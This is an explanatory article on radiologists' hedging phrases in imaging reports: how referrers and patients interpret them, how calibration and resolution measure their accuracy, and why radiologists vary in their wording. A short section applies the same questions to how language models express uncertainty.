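# Radiologists' hedging vocabulary as a model for AI expressions of uncertainty

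## What does a radiologist's hedge do, and how would one tell whether it is accurate?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT scans. Usually another doctor treats the patient, and the radiologist reports to that doctor in writing. An image often fits more than one disease, so radiologists express their doubt in stock phrases such as "likely", "may represent" and "cannot exclude". A certainty phrase is any word or phrase that conveys how sure the writer is. For decades researchers have measured what readers take these phrases to mean, and how often the disease turns out to be there. Their results now matter for language models (AI systems trained on text to write answers) too, because these models also express doubt in words, and people act on their answers.

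### How a report is made and read

The doctor who orders a scan, called the referrer, sends the radiologist a clinical question, such as whether a patient with a cough and fever has pneumonia. The radiologist looks at the images, compares them with any older ones, and dictates a report. Most reports have two main parts. The findings describe what is visible, such as a pale patch in the right lung and a heart of normal size. The impression, or conclusion, gives the radiologist's view of what the findings mean. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) collected reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, and 98% of the reports had an impression.

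The British radiologist McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, says the conclusion is the only section of a report that busy clinicians are sure to read, particularly when the report is long. The choice of certainty phrase there therefore matters a lot, and more than it used to. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, notes that referrers and radiologists meet less often than they did, and that with off-site reporting they may be complete strangers. A referrer who knows the radiologist can learn how likely a finding is when that person calls it "possible", but a referrer who doesn't has only the word to go on.

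Patients now read the reports as well, often first. Until January 2022, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, held reports back from patients for 36 hours. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* that half of the outpatients there who opened their report within a day of its release did so within 1.1 hours. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) reported in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* that 58% of US adults with recent test results of any kind saw them online before hearing from their clinician. Of those early readers, 66% said they understood the results well, but nobody tested their understanding.

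### One image, four impressions

Suppose a chest X-ray shows an opacity (a pale patch) in the lower part of the right lung. The radiologist could write any of these:

- Right lower lobe opacity, diagnostic of pneumonia.
- Right lower lobe opacity, likely pneumonia.
- Right lower lobe opacity, may represent pneumonia.
- Right lower lobe opacity, unlikely to be pneumonia.

The patch is the same in all four, but the wording may change the patient's care over the next few days. In an example from MIT News, a doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia might order a CT scan to confirm it, while a doctor who reads "likely" might start antibiotics at once and order further tests.

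It is tempting to ask simply whether the radiologist expressed the "uncertainty" correctly. But that word covers five different things:

- what the radiologist believes, say that pneumonia has a 70% chance
- the phrase the radiologist picks
- the probability a reader takes from the phrase
- how often pneumonia is present among patients whose reports contain that phrase
- what the referrer does next

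A radiologist's belief, the wording of the report, the referrer's interpretation and the final diagnosis can each differ from the others. For example, a radiologist who thinks pneumonia is 70% likely may write "may represent pneumonia" out of habit. The referrer may take that to mean 40% and order a CT, which may show pneumonia. The radiologist's belief was reasonable and the patient got the right diagnosis, but the wording still misled the referrer about the radiologist's confidence.

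Much of the research looks contradictory because studies compare different items among the five. Reader surveys compare the phrase with the probability or rank that people attach to it. In *Communication in radiology*, for instance, radiologists and referring physicians at a cancer center ranked the same terms by certainty. These surveys involve no patients, so even perfect agreement among the readers would not show whether the disease is present when a radiologist uses the word.

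Other researchers count how often radiologists hedge. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, ran software over 642,569 impressions by 171 radiologists at one American center and found at least one uncertainty term in 33.8% of them. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%. These counts cannot show whether the radiologist at 55% is timid or gets harder scans.

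Researchers have to compare a phrase with what the patient turned out to have to learn whether it is accurate. Wang and colleagues did this with 2,662 pairs of reports, each pair covering a chest X-ray and a chest CT of the same patient taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. The CT reports contain certainty phrases too, so this standard also depends partly on radiologists' opinions.

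Belief is the hardest of the five to measure because a report records only the phrase. Researchers can ask for a number instead. In the experiment for *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices entered the probability that a pictured white blood cell was of a kind that can indicate cancer. This design compares belief with fact but doesn't test the words people use to express uncertainty.

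McCoubrie cites evidence that referrers follow a recommendation more often when the radiologist states it in absolute rather than conditional terms. But referrers' actions are a poor guide to what they believe, because actions also depend on the stakes. A doctor may treat a disease that is only 30% likely if the disease is dangerous and the treatment is harmless.

### Calibration, with numbers

The usual standard of accuracy for a certainty phrase is calibration, or how closely the probability the phrase stands for matches how often the claim turns out true. If a calibrated radiologist gives each patient in a large group a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30% of them have it. A single case can't show whether the radiologist is calibrated, because even an accurate "unlikely" allows for some patients who have pneumonia.

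Take 100 invented reports in which the radiologist uses only two phrases. Referrers take "likely" as 75% and "unlikely" as 10%.

| Phrase | Reports | Probability readers take from it | Patients with the disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 60 | 75% | 36 | 60% | 15 points |
| "unlikely" | 40 | 10% | 8 | 20% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often the radiologist uses each phrase. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

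The calculation ignores the sign of each gap so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Taken at face value, the phrases imply that 49 patients have the disease (45 among the "likely" and 4 among the "unlikely"), and 44 have it, so the radiologist looks nearly right on totals alone. But "likely" overstated the amount of disease and "unlikely" understated it. These errors partly cancel in the total but not for the patients, since each patient's report used only one of the phrases.

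In a sample this small, a few cases can also change the result a good deal. If 5 of the 40 "unlikely" patients had the disease instead of 8, the gap for that phrase would be 2.5 points rather than 10.

The arithmetic doesn't establish whether the 13 points of error are the radiologist's or the referrers'. If referrers learned to take "likely" as 60% and "unlikely" as 20%, the error would fall to zero without the radiologist changing a word. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* contains a more general version of this point: if a judge says 80% about images that show the cell in question 60% of the time, anyone making a decision can treat that 80% as 60%. A phrase is therefore accurate or inaccurate only relative to a particular interpretation of it, and a calibration study is only as good as its source for that interpretation.

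Assigning each phrase a single probability is also a simplification. Wang and colleagues instead gave each phrase a spread of probabilities, fitted to a survey of 142 radiologists. "Maybe", for example, could be a distribution that peaks at 50% and falls off toward either end. The idea of calibration still applies, though the calculations are more complicated.

### Calibrated and useless

Of the same 100 patients, 44 have the disease, so the base rate (the share of the group with the disease) is 44%. A second radiologist who wrote "44% chance of disease" on every report without opening the images would have an expected calibration error of zero, because the prediction matches the base rate. By that measure, the second radiologist would do 13 points better than the first.

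No referrer would want the second radiologist's reports. Suppose a referrer treats patients whose chance of disease is above 50%. With the second radiologist's reports, the referrer treats nobody and misses all 44 sick patients. With the first radiologist's reports, the referrer treats the 60 "likely" patients, who include 36 of the 44 sick patients and 24 people who are well. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the same argument about rain. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but people need forecasts that vary to decide when to carry an umbrella.

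The second radiologist's phrases lack informativeness, which is how well a writer's phrases separate true claims from false ones. One common measure of this, called resolution, is the average squared distance between each phrase's observed frequency and the base rate, using the same weights as before. For the first radiologist that is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.44)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.44)², or about 0.038. For the second it is zero. A radiologist whose phrases perfectly separated sick patients from well ones would reach 0.246 in this group. The calculation does not use the 75% or the 10%, so teaching readers to interpret the phrases differently can correct calibration without making the phrases more informative.

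Calibration still matters, but only for some decisions. At a treatment threshold of 50%, the first radiologist's 13-point error doesn't affect who gets treated, because "likely" is above the threshold and "unlikely" is below it by both the readers' numbers and the true frequencies. A referrer who treats only above 70% will wrongly start treatment after reading "likely", which readers take to mean 75% when the true figure is 60%. A referrer who stops investigating below 15% will send home the "unlikely" patients, one in five of whom has the disease.

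Resolution also doesn't determine which of two calibrated writers is better, because that depends on what the referrer has to decide. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* includes an example that carries over to radiologists. In a group where half the patients have the disease, one writer is certain about a third of them, calling half of these sick and half well, and gives everyone else a 50% chance of disease. Another gives half the patients about a 21% chance and the rest about 79%. Both writers are perfectly calibrated and have the same resolution. The first is more useful to a doctor who intervenes when the chance of disease is above 25%, and the second to a doctor who intervenes above 50%.

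### Honest doubt and evasion

In its neutral sense, a hedge is a certainty phrase that weakens a claim, but radiologists mostly use the word as a criticism. McCoubrie adopts a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment", and Brady repeats the suggestion that the specialty's logo should show a weasel eating a waffle under a hedge.

Yet much of the doubt is real. Radiologists face considerable diagnostic uncertainty "more often than not", according to *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (2017). *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* attributes hedging to actual doubt and difficult cases, but also to fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news. A phrase such as "may represent" can come from any of these.

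To check their software against human judgment, Callen and colleagues asked two radiologists to mark impressions in which the writer was "communicating uncertainty or hedging", as a single category. The two agreed on 84% of the reports they both read. This is decent evidence that people can recognize the language of doubt, but not that they can tell from a report whether the doubt was sincere.

Comparing reports with patient outcomes helps somewhat. If a radiologist can tell the probable pneumonias from the improbable ones but writes "may represent" for all of them, the reports omit that distinction and will show low informativeness. But a radiologist who can't tell them apart will produce the same record. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to ask the radiologist privately for a probability, or see whether colleagues do better with the same images.

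A radiologist can make honest doubt easier to recognize by giving the reason for it. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) asks for either an opinion or an explanation of the limitations, with further tests suggested when necessary. McCoubrie prefers to explain the doubt in ordinary sentences in the conclusion, much as one would to a colleague in person. "May represent pneumonia or partial collapse of the lung; the patient could not take a full breath, and a repeat X-ray would help" expresses as much doubt as "may represent pneumonia" alone, but the referrer now knows why the radiologist is unsure and what might remove the doubt.

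### The same questions for a language model

The same five questions apply to a language model. Suppose a user asks about a drug interaction and the answer includes "probably". One can ask what estimate inside the model, if any, lies behind the word, why the model produced that word and not another, what probability the user takes from it, how often the model's "probably" answers are right, and whether the user goes on to check. It is hard to say what in a model corresponds to a radiologist's belief. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, but that is the probability of a wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Comparing phrases with outcomes is easier. Wang and colleagues applied their calibration measures to six language models as well as to radiologists, by having the models attach one of twelve phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely", to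 their answers to test questions. The base-rate trick also works for models. If a model is right 70% of the time, adds "probably" to every answer, and its users take "probably" as 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the word doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

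## What probabilities do doctors and patients read into the phrases?

Researchers have used different tasks to test how readers interpret certainty phrases. Some asked readers for a percentage, some had them choose from a few probability ranges, and some had them rank the phrases by strength. These differences explain much of the apparent disagreement among published results.

### The same doctor on different days

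In a small experiment from 2000, eleven clinicians (three radiologists, three rheumatologists and five orthopaedic surgeons) judged the 18 expressions of probability that appeared most often in a series of radiology reports. They marked the probability of each as a point on a line. Unlike one-off questionnaires, the experiment retested them, on four occasions at least a week apart.

The clinicians disagreed considerably about the probabilities that many common expressions conveyed. Individual clinicians also gave the same expression different probabilities in different sessions. They were most consistent on "absent", "excludes", "unlikely", "probable", "certain" and "definite", four of which express near certainty.

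Wang and colleagues treat a phrase as a spread of probabilities because its meaning varies both within and between people. One person may use "high confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, and another may have a different range in mind. A questionnaire that people fill in once can't separate these two kinds of variation. If the answers for a phrase run from 50% to 90%, part of that variation may come from doctors who would have answered differently the following week.

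### Ten phrases about cancer that has spread

In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists* (2016), Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues varied the certainty phrase in a hypothetical report about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread from where it began) and asked how likely it was that the patient had it. Respondents chose from 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% and 100%. The study included 59 radiologists and 100 primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, with more than 15 years of practice on average, according to Medscape Medical News' *Jargon Plagues Radiology Reports, Including About Cancers* (2017).

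Radiologists and primary care doctors agreed on which phrases are strong and which are weak. Large shares of each group assigned 100% to "diagnostic for" and "represents", and the lowest available answer, 0–25%, to "may represent" and "cannot exclude". (The published abstract gives that lowest answer as 0%.) But radiologists assigned higher probabilities than primary care doctors to five of the ten phrases: "diagnostic for", "represents", "suspicious for", "consistent with" and "compatible with".

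Testing ten phrases can occasionally produce a difference by chance. A strict correction would count only P values below .005, where the P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't really differ. "Represents", "compatible with" and "consistent with" meet that threshold, the last by a wide margin.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis asked patients the same question. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) reports answers from 59 radiologists and 115 patients waiting for outpatient scans. The phrases, bands and number of radiologists match those in the study by Gunn and colleagues. The two groups of radiologists may therefore be the same people, so their answers may not be independent confirmations.

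Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues surveyed only radiologists for *How certain are radiologists*. They approached 107 at a large teaching hospital in Philadelphia, and 54 of them sorted 26 terms into five levels of probability: below 10%, about 25%, about 50%, about 75% and above 90%.

The table combines the three surveys. Ridley's columns show the band that the median answer fell in, and the column for Lakhani and colleagues shows the level they assigned to each phrase. The wording differed slightly between surveys ("likely" or "likely represents", "not excluded" or "cannot be excluded").

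| Phrase | Radiologists, Lakhani and colleagues | Radiologists, Ridley | Primary care doctors compared with radiologists, Gunn and colleagues | Patients, Ridley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "diagnostic for" | above 90% | 100% | lower | 76–99% |
| "represents" | above 90% | 100% | lower | 76–99% |
| "consistent with" | above 90% | 76–99% | lower | 51–75% |
| "compatible with" | above 90% | 76–99% | lower | 51–75% |
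| "likely" | about 75% | 76–99% | no difference reported | 51–75% |
| "probably" | about 75% | 76–99% | no difference reported | 100% |
| "suspicious for" | about 75% | 51–75% | lower | 26–50% |
| "concerning for" | about 75% | 51–75% | no difference reported | 51–75% |
| "may represent" | about 50% | 26–50% | no difference reported | 51–75% |
| "cannot exclude" | 25% or less | 26–50% | no difference reported | 26–50% |

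### "Consistent with", "likely" and "cannot exclude"

About three quarters of the radiologists in Gunn and colleagues' survey took "consistent with metastatic disease" to mean a probability above 75%, but fewer than half of the primary care doctors did. Gunn told Medscape Medical News that most radiologists would call the phrase "a slam-dunk diagnosis", but about a quarter of the radiologists surveyed did not take it to mean a probability above 75%.

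The Philadelphia radiologists rated "consistent with" 4.60 on average, on a scale where 5 means above 90%. Their ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of scatter around the average) of 0.66, the third highest of the 26 terms after "not excluded" (0.74) and "compatible with" (0.67). In *Communication in radiology*, doctors at the Brazilian cancer center placed ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favor). Radiologists gave "consistent" 9.00 on average, and referrers gave it 8.65.

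A likely reason for the gap is that "consistent with" has both an ordinary and a professional meaning, though none of these surveys tested this. In ordinary English, evidence is consistent with a claim if it doesn't contradict it. A cough is consistent with lung cancer, though very few people with a cough have it. Many radiologists, however, use the phrase to mean something close to a diagnosis. "Compatible with" has the same double meaning and also causes confusion in several of the surveys.

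Doctors disagree less about "likely". The Philadelphia radiologists scored it 3.67 on average, where 4 stands for about 75%, with a fairly small standard deviation of 0.52. Gunn and colleagues report no significant difference between radiologists and primary care doctors on "likely represents". Patients gave that phrase a lower probability than radiologists did, with a median answer of 51–75% compared with 76–99%.

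The Philadelphia radiologists rated "most likely" higher than "likely", at 4.49, about halfway between 75% and the top level. But in a survey of emergency doctors and radiologists, described below, "most likely" was the phrase most specifically associated with about 75%. The phrase can also mean only that a disease is more likely than the others on a list. If three diseases have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the one at 40% is the most likely, even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

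Doctors agree that "cannot exclude" is weak, but the surveys reveal little about how weak. The Philadelphia radiologists rated "not excluded" 1.56 on average, between "below 10%" and "about 25%", and their ratings varied more for it than for any other term. In Ridley's figures, patients took "cannot be excluded" to mean a slightly higher probability of disease than radiologists did, although the median answer in both groups was 26–50%. The bands are too wide at this end of the scale. A doctor who takes the phrase to mean a 1% chance of cancer and one who takes it to mean 20% both tick 0–25%, but they might well treat the patient differently.

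### Patients and the word "probably"

Radiologists and patients read significantly different probabilities into eight of the ten phrases in Ridley's report. The exceptions were "concerning for" and "may represent". Patients also agreed less among themselves than radiologists did.

Patients in the same research read more certainty into "probably" than into "diagnostic for", although radiologists use "probably" as a hedge and "diagnostic for" as one of their firmest phrases. *Patients' Interpretations of Radiology Reports* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2016) gives average scores for 115 patients, on a scale from 1 (the lowest band) to 5 (100%). "Probably" scored highest at 4.16, above "represents" at 3.51 and "diagnostic for" at 3.33. The lowest were "suspicious for" at 2.41 and "cannot exclude" at 2.23. The median answer for "probably" was 100%, so at least half of the patients took it to mean that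 the cancer was definitely there.

Patients also separated phrases that radiologists treat as near-synonyms. They put "likely" in the 51–75% band and "probably" at 100%, while the radiologists' median for both was 76–99%. Perhaps "probably metastatic disease" sounds like the way a doctor breaks bad news, and "diagnostic for" sounds like jargon. The survey can't confirm that, and a result this strange from a single hospital needs replication. The patients were also fairly well educated (55% had completed college and another 12% had postgraduate education).

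A patient who reads "consistent with metastatic disease" on a portal may take it to mean about a 50% chance, when the radiologist meant that the cancer has almost certainly spread. A patient who reads "probably" may be more certain than the radiologist was.

Plainer language helps readers understand a report but doesn't necessarily give them an accurate sense of the probability. *The impact of different radiology report formats on patient information processing*, a systematic review, describes a study in which patients with prostate cancer said that lay summaries made their overall cancer risk seem higher. In another study it covers, a structured format helped people understand how likely cancer was.

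### Emergency doctors and "compatible with"

Emergency doctors read radiology reports all day and must act on them within hours, so they might interpret the phrases more like radiologists than primary care doctors do. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, surveyed 42 emergency doctors and 32 radiologists at one academic institution. For each of 18 phrases, respondents chose a probability of below 10%, about 25%, about 50%, about 75% or above 90%. The two groups differed significantly only on "compatible with", which radiologists read as more probable.

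That is encouraging, but a significance test can easily miss a moderate difference in groups this small, so the lack of a significant difference for 17 phrases doesn't prove that the groups agreed on them. The one significant difference (P = .02) is also weak evidence on its own. If the groups agreed on all 18 phrases, 18 independent tests would still produce at least one P value that low about 30% of the time.

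Surveys have repeatedly found differences in how groups interpret "compatible with." Primary care doctors read it as a lower probability than radiologists did in Gunn and colleagues' survey, as did patients in Ridley's. The *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022) had radiologists and emergency doctors at seven American academic centers, along with a national email group of radiologists interested in quality assurance, assign a percentage to each phrase. Radiologists and emergency doctors generally agreed, except on "compatible with" and a stock description of liver lesions too small to characterize. Because the difference over "compatible with" recurs across surveys, it is probably not due to chance.

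The Brazilian doctors are the exception. Radiologists at the cancer center placed "compatible" at 9.21 out of 10, and referrers at 9.24. They presumably answered in Portuguese, where the equivalent word may not have the same double meaning in practice. The referrers also worked at the same center as the radiologists, and more than half were cancer specialists. Either the language or the referrers' background could explain the match, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

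### Why ranking makes agreement look poor

Studies that asked doctors to rank phrases found the weakest agreement. According to *Communication in radiology*, Khorasani and colleagues found in 2003 that radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly on how to order 15 terms from most to least certain. The Brazilian researchers adapted that method and found similarly poor agreement, with a kappa of 0.10 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

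Lakhani and colleagues, who say the 2003 study used 12 terms, object that that many are hard to rank consistently. Their own radiologists sorted more than twice as many terms into five levels and were "fairly consistent". Ranking can make doctors seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose two doctors rank ten phrases and agree about everything except "compatible with", which one puts at the top and the other at the bottom. Moving that phrase shifts each of the others by one place, so the doctors give no phrase the same rank even though they put nine of the ten in the same order. If they had sorted the phrases into five levels instead, they would have disagreed only about "compatible with".

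The Brazilian doctors seem to have avoided part of this problem by not ranking the phrases strictly. If everyone had used each number from 1 to 10 once, the ten averages in each group would add up to 55. They add up to about 64 in both groups, so many people must have given several phrases the same high number. But with ten numbers to choose from, two people could still easily differ by one, and standard kappa counts a 7 and an 8 for "probably" as just as much of a mismatch as a 2 and a 9.

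Asking doctors to choose from probability bands can hide disagreement. If one doctor takes a phrase to mean 77% and another takes it to mean 98%, both will tick 76–99%. The band edges also affect the answers. If the top band is 100%, a doctor who never regards a scan as proof will choose the band below it, even for "diagnostic for", but the same doctor could choose a top band of "above 90%". This could explain some of the gap between radiologists and primary care doctors on the strongest phrases.

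Ranks don't give probabilities either. A doctor who ranks "probably" above "possible" may be thinking of 80% and 30%, or of 55% and 50%. A radiologist can learn from the Brazilian results which of two phrases readers find stronger, but not whether readers take either one to mean a probability high enough to justify a biopsy.

Radiologists' and referrers' averages are generally similar, but they put four of the middle phrases in nearly opposite orders. From highest to lowest, the radiologists' averages were "suspicious" (8.20), "suggestive" (7.80), "probably" (7.75) and "possible" (6.93). The referrers' were "probably" (8.03), "possible" (7.79), "suggestive" (7.59) and "suspicious" (7.44). A radiologist at that hospital who chose "suspicious" over "possible" to convey more concern would, if anything, have conveyed less to the average referrer.

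### Similar averages, scattered readers

Most of these researchers compared the average answers of different professions. But even when two professions agree on average, a referrer can misread a report if they and the radiologist who wrote it mean different things by the same phrase. Suppose all radiologists use "likely" to mean 70%, while half of referrers read it as 50% and half as 90%. Both professions would average 70%, but every referrer would misread the word by 20 percentage points.

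Individual answers also vary widely. Among the Brazilian radiologists, ratings of "indeterminate" ranged from 1 to 10, and one person rated "compatible" 1 when the median was 10. That person may have read the scale backwards, but the *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* found the same pattern with percentages. The professions' averages and medians often differed by a statistically significant but minor amount, while individual answers within each profession covered a wide range. The survey concludes that doctors should avoid probabilistic phrases or define them, which is a stronger warning than "generally, there was agreement" would suggest.

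In the previous section's invented example, 60% of the patients whose radiologist wrote "likely" had the disease. That radiologist is therefore 10 points too cautious for a referrer who takes the word to mean 50%, and 30 points too bold for one who takes it to mean 90%. A calibration study that uses the average reader's number may be accurate for only a few readers.

Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, asked 33 radiologists and 67 other people, including medical students, to translate words and phrases into percentage ranges. Most people in the two groups agreed on 26 of 36 questions. The ten exceptions included "probable" and "suggestive of", but also "normal" and "none detected", which don't look like hedges. Because the comparison group mixed students with practicing doctors, some of the difference may be due to experience rather than profession.

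### Phrases without a patient

A referrer who reads "likely" in a report already knows the patient's age, symptoms and blood results, and usually had an opinion about the diagnosis before ordering the scan. The questionnaires mostly leave out this context or give only the name of a disease.

*Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics*, in Diagnostic Imaging, describes an early survey that A.J. Yun of Stanford presented in a talk. Yun took the 11 most common phrases, including "likely", "consistent with" and "may represent", from the impressions of 250 consecutive chest X-ray reports filed in June 2002. Twenty radiologists and 20 internists then gave a percentage for each phrase. Some saw the phrases next to heart failure and others next to lung cancer.

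Across all the doctors and phrases, the same words implied a higher probability of heart failure than of lung cancer. Radiologists also gave higher numbers than internists for both diseases, which fits what Gunn and colleagues found later. The difference between diseases may reflect base rates, since heart failure is common among hospital patients, or the doctors may have been reacting to how serious each disease is. With 40 doctors divided between two professions and two diseases, the survey is too small to show which. The difference is still a reason for caution about applying numbers for "metastatic disease" to a report about pneumonia, and most of the figures in the table above come from questions about metastatic disease.

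Interviews get closer to the real situation but don't produce numbers. For *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism* (2025), Westafer, Walsh and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency doctors and 17 hospital physicians about CT reports that left it unclear whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung. Most described no organized way of handling such reports. They often started blood thinners, which they saw as the cautious choice, and left further testing to whoever saw the patient next.

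Many of them liked the general idea of standard wording for uncertainty, but most resisted putting numbers on it in these reports. Many worried that a percentage would leave them without a clear course of action. The emergency doctors in the multicenter survey similarly wanted the report to recommend a next step, in addition to giving a concise answer to the clinical question.

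## Why do radiologists use different words for the same degree of doubt?

In a survey published in 2019, researchers collected 16 common phrases from earlier publications and asked the 239 radiologists at an academic hospital for their preferred phrase at each of six levels of certainty. Of these, 142 answered. In most surveys of readers, by contrast, participants are given a phrase and asked for a probability.

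| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Radiologists who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | "consistent with" | 64 (45.1%) |
| Very high likelihood | "highly suggestive of" | 66 (46.5%) |
| High likelihood | "most likely" | 44 (31.0%) |
| Intermediate likelihood | "may represent" | 72 (50.7%) |
| Low likelihood | "unlikely" | 67 (47.2%) |
| Very low likelihood | "very unlikely" | 57 (40.1%) |

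A slim majority of the radiologists chose "may represent", and no other phrase had a majority. If two of these radiologists were completely sure of the same diagnosis, there would be about a 20% chance that both would choose "consistent with". At the "high likelihood" level, the chance that both would choose "most likely" would be about 9%.

The researchers measured overall agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the basic version for words, observed disagreement is how often two radiologists choose different phrases for the same level, and chance disagreement is how often two answers differ when drawn at random from all levels combined. Alpha is 1 when radiologists always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Here it was 0.217, so the radiologists disagreed about 78%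 as much as expected by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

Radiologists probably disagree less about meaning than about wording. A cluster analysis sorted the phrases into six groups by the level of certainty they were used to express, so many radiologists who chose different words chose near-synonyms. The basic version of alpha doesn't capture this overlap because it counts "most likely" and "highly suggestive of" as a complete mismatch.

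The favorite phrase for complete certainty is also a risky choice, since many primary care doctors read "consistent with" as much less than certain.

### What radiologists write in practice

The wording radiologists say they prefer in a questionnaire may differ from what they dictate. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* covers 5,598 reports of abdominal X-rays, CT and MRI scans from one academic center between July and September 2016. Software searched the impressions for 16 phrases and found at least one in 2,071 reports (37%). "Likely" and "may represent" were the most common.

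The researchers were mainly interested in "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", three phrases on which earlier surveys had found good agreement between radiologists and referrers. Of the 2,071 reports, 119 (6%) contained at least one of them. Among the 13 senior radiologists, the share of reports that did so ranged from 0% to 14%. With about nine such reports per radiologist, some of that spread must be chance, but a statistical test showed more variation than chance would explain.

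"Good agreement" somewhat overstates the consensus, though, because primary care doctors read "diagnostic for" and "represents" as weaker than radiologists do. A radiologist who switched to these phrases would avoid only some of the confusion.

Researchers counted certainty phrases in a larger set of reports, which included nearly all those from an academic center in 2016 but excluded mammograms and a few other types. Of the 370,881 reports, 159,151 (43%) contained a certainty phrase, as did 68% of the CT reports. After adjusting for scan type, subspecialty and trainee involvement, the researchers found that individual radiologists still differed significantly in how often they used the three "good agreement" phrases.

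Callen and colleagues used software to count hedging terms at the University of California. Their list was much longer and included "versus", "may" and "no definite", so their overall rate isn't comparable with the 37% and 43% above.

### Experience and the type of scan

The Applied Radiology editorial *Let's trim those overgrown hedges* argues that much vague reporting disappears with training and experience, but that a good deal persists as routine. Callen and colleagues found no significant link between years of experience and the use of uncertainty terms, but they could test this on only 20 radiologists after excluding everyone who had read less than 1% of the scans. The correlation was 0.19, and with 20 people it would have needed to be about 0.45 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

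*Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* (Cuna, Rathore and colleagues, 2024) cites a multicenter study by Crombé and colleagues of more than 30,000 CT and MRI scans read by 165 radiologists. That study also found no link with experience, and neither did the paper's own, much smaller study of 22 pediatric radiologists with 5 to 24 years of practice. These results make it unlikely that inexperience is the main reason qualified radiologists differ.

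The type of scan matters in some comparisons but not others. Callen and colleagues found no significant difference between CT and MRI. Cuna and colleagues compared 113 X-ray reports with 24 ultrasound reports on 16 premature babies who might have a dangerous bowel disease. Three investigators scored the wording from 1 (least uncertain) to 4 (most uncertain). For gas in the bowel wall, a key sign of the disease, the median score was 3 for X-rays and 1 for ultrasound. Ultrasound shows this gas more clearly, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in doubt. However, ultrasound reports also followed a standard template more often, which may have made them sound firmer.

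Subspecialty matters more than Callen and colleagues' main finding suggests. Chest and abdominal radiologists used uncertainty terms in 55% and 54% of impressions, compared with 30% on the general service, which mostly reads plain X-rays. Individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%, and much of that spread could come from what each person reads. Callen and colleagues report that radiologists also varied within subspecialties, and the larger study found the same for word choice after its adjustments. Neither study could adjust for how hard each scan was to interpret.

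### Habit and training

Brady notes that trainee radiologists rarely receive much formal teaching in report writing, and that much of the teaching they do get reflects the trainer's personal preferences. If each trainer passes on their own vocabulary, one department can end up with several, as the preference survey found.

The abdominal study is compatible with this but can't confirm it. Reports written with a trainee used the "good agreement" phrases about as often as reports by senior radiologists alone. The trainees may have picked up their seniors' wording, or the seniors, who signed every report, may have edited the trainees' wording. Teaching does seem able to change the wording radiologists use. In *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, certainty phrases fell from about two per report to about one after a teaching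 session. However, the study had only 40 or 50 reports in each round, used different cases each time and had no comparison group.

The case for habit therefore rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Radiologists still differ after researchers account for the obvious features of their work. Habit is a natural explanation for the remaining differences, but so are skill and tolerance of doubt, and researchers can't separate the three using the reports alone.

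### Missing clinical history

*Using Analysis of Speech and Linguistics to Characterize Uncertainty in Radiology Reporting* (Reiner, 2012) distinguishes external uncertainty, which comes from poor or insufficient data, from internal uncertainty, which comes from the radiologist's own lack of knowledge or decisiveness. A radiologist who doesn't know why the patient came in has good reason to be unsure, and this uncertainty is external because it comes from missing history.

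Radiologists often receive incomplete requests for scans. In one study that Cuna and colleagues describe, reviewers compared the requests for 315 CT and MRI scans with the referrers' notes. They found that the requests were incomplete in 81% of cases, and thought that missing or conflicting information could affect the interpretation in 43%.

McCoubrie says that a clear history lets the radiologist reduce or even eliminate hedging. The research behind that claim is mostly about accuracy. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, of which 16 measured accuracy and only three measured the radiologist's confidence. In one of those three, seven readers looked at 226 foot X-rays twice, the second time with a diagram showing where the foot hurt. Their average confidence and accuracy rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.4 and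 from 79% to 82%, but confidence scores don't measure how radiologists word their reports.

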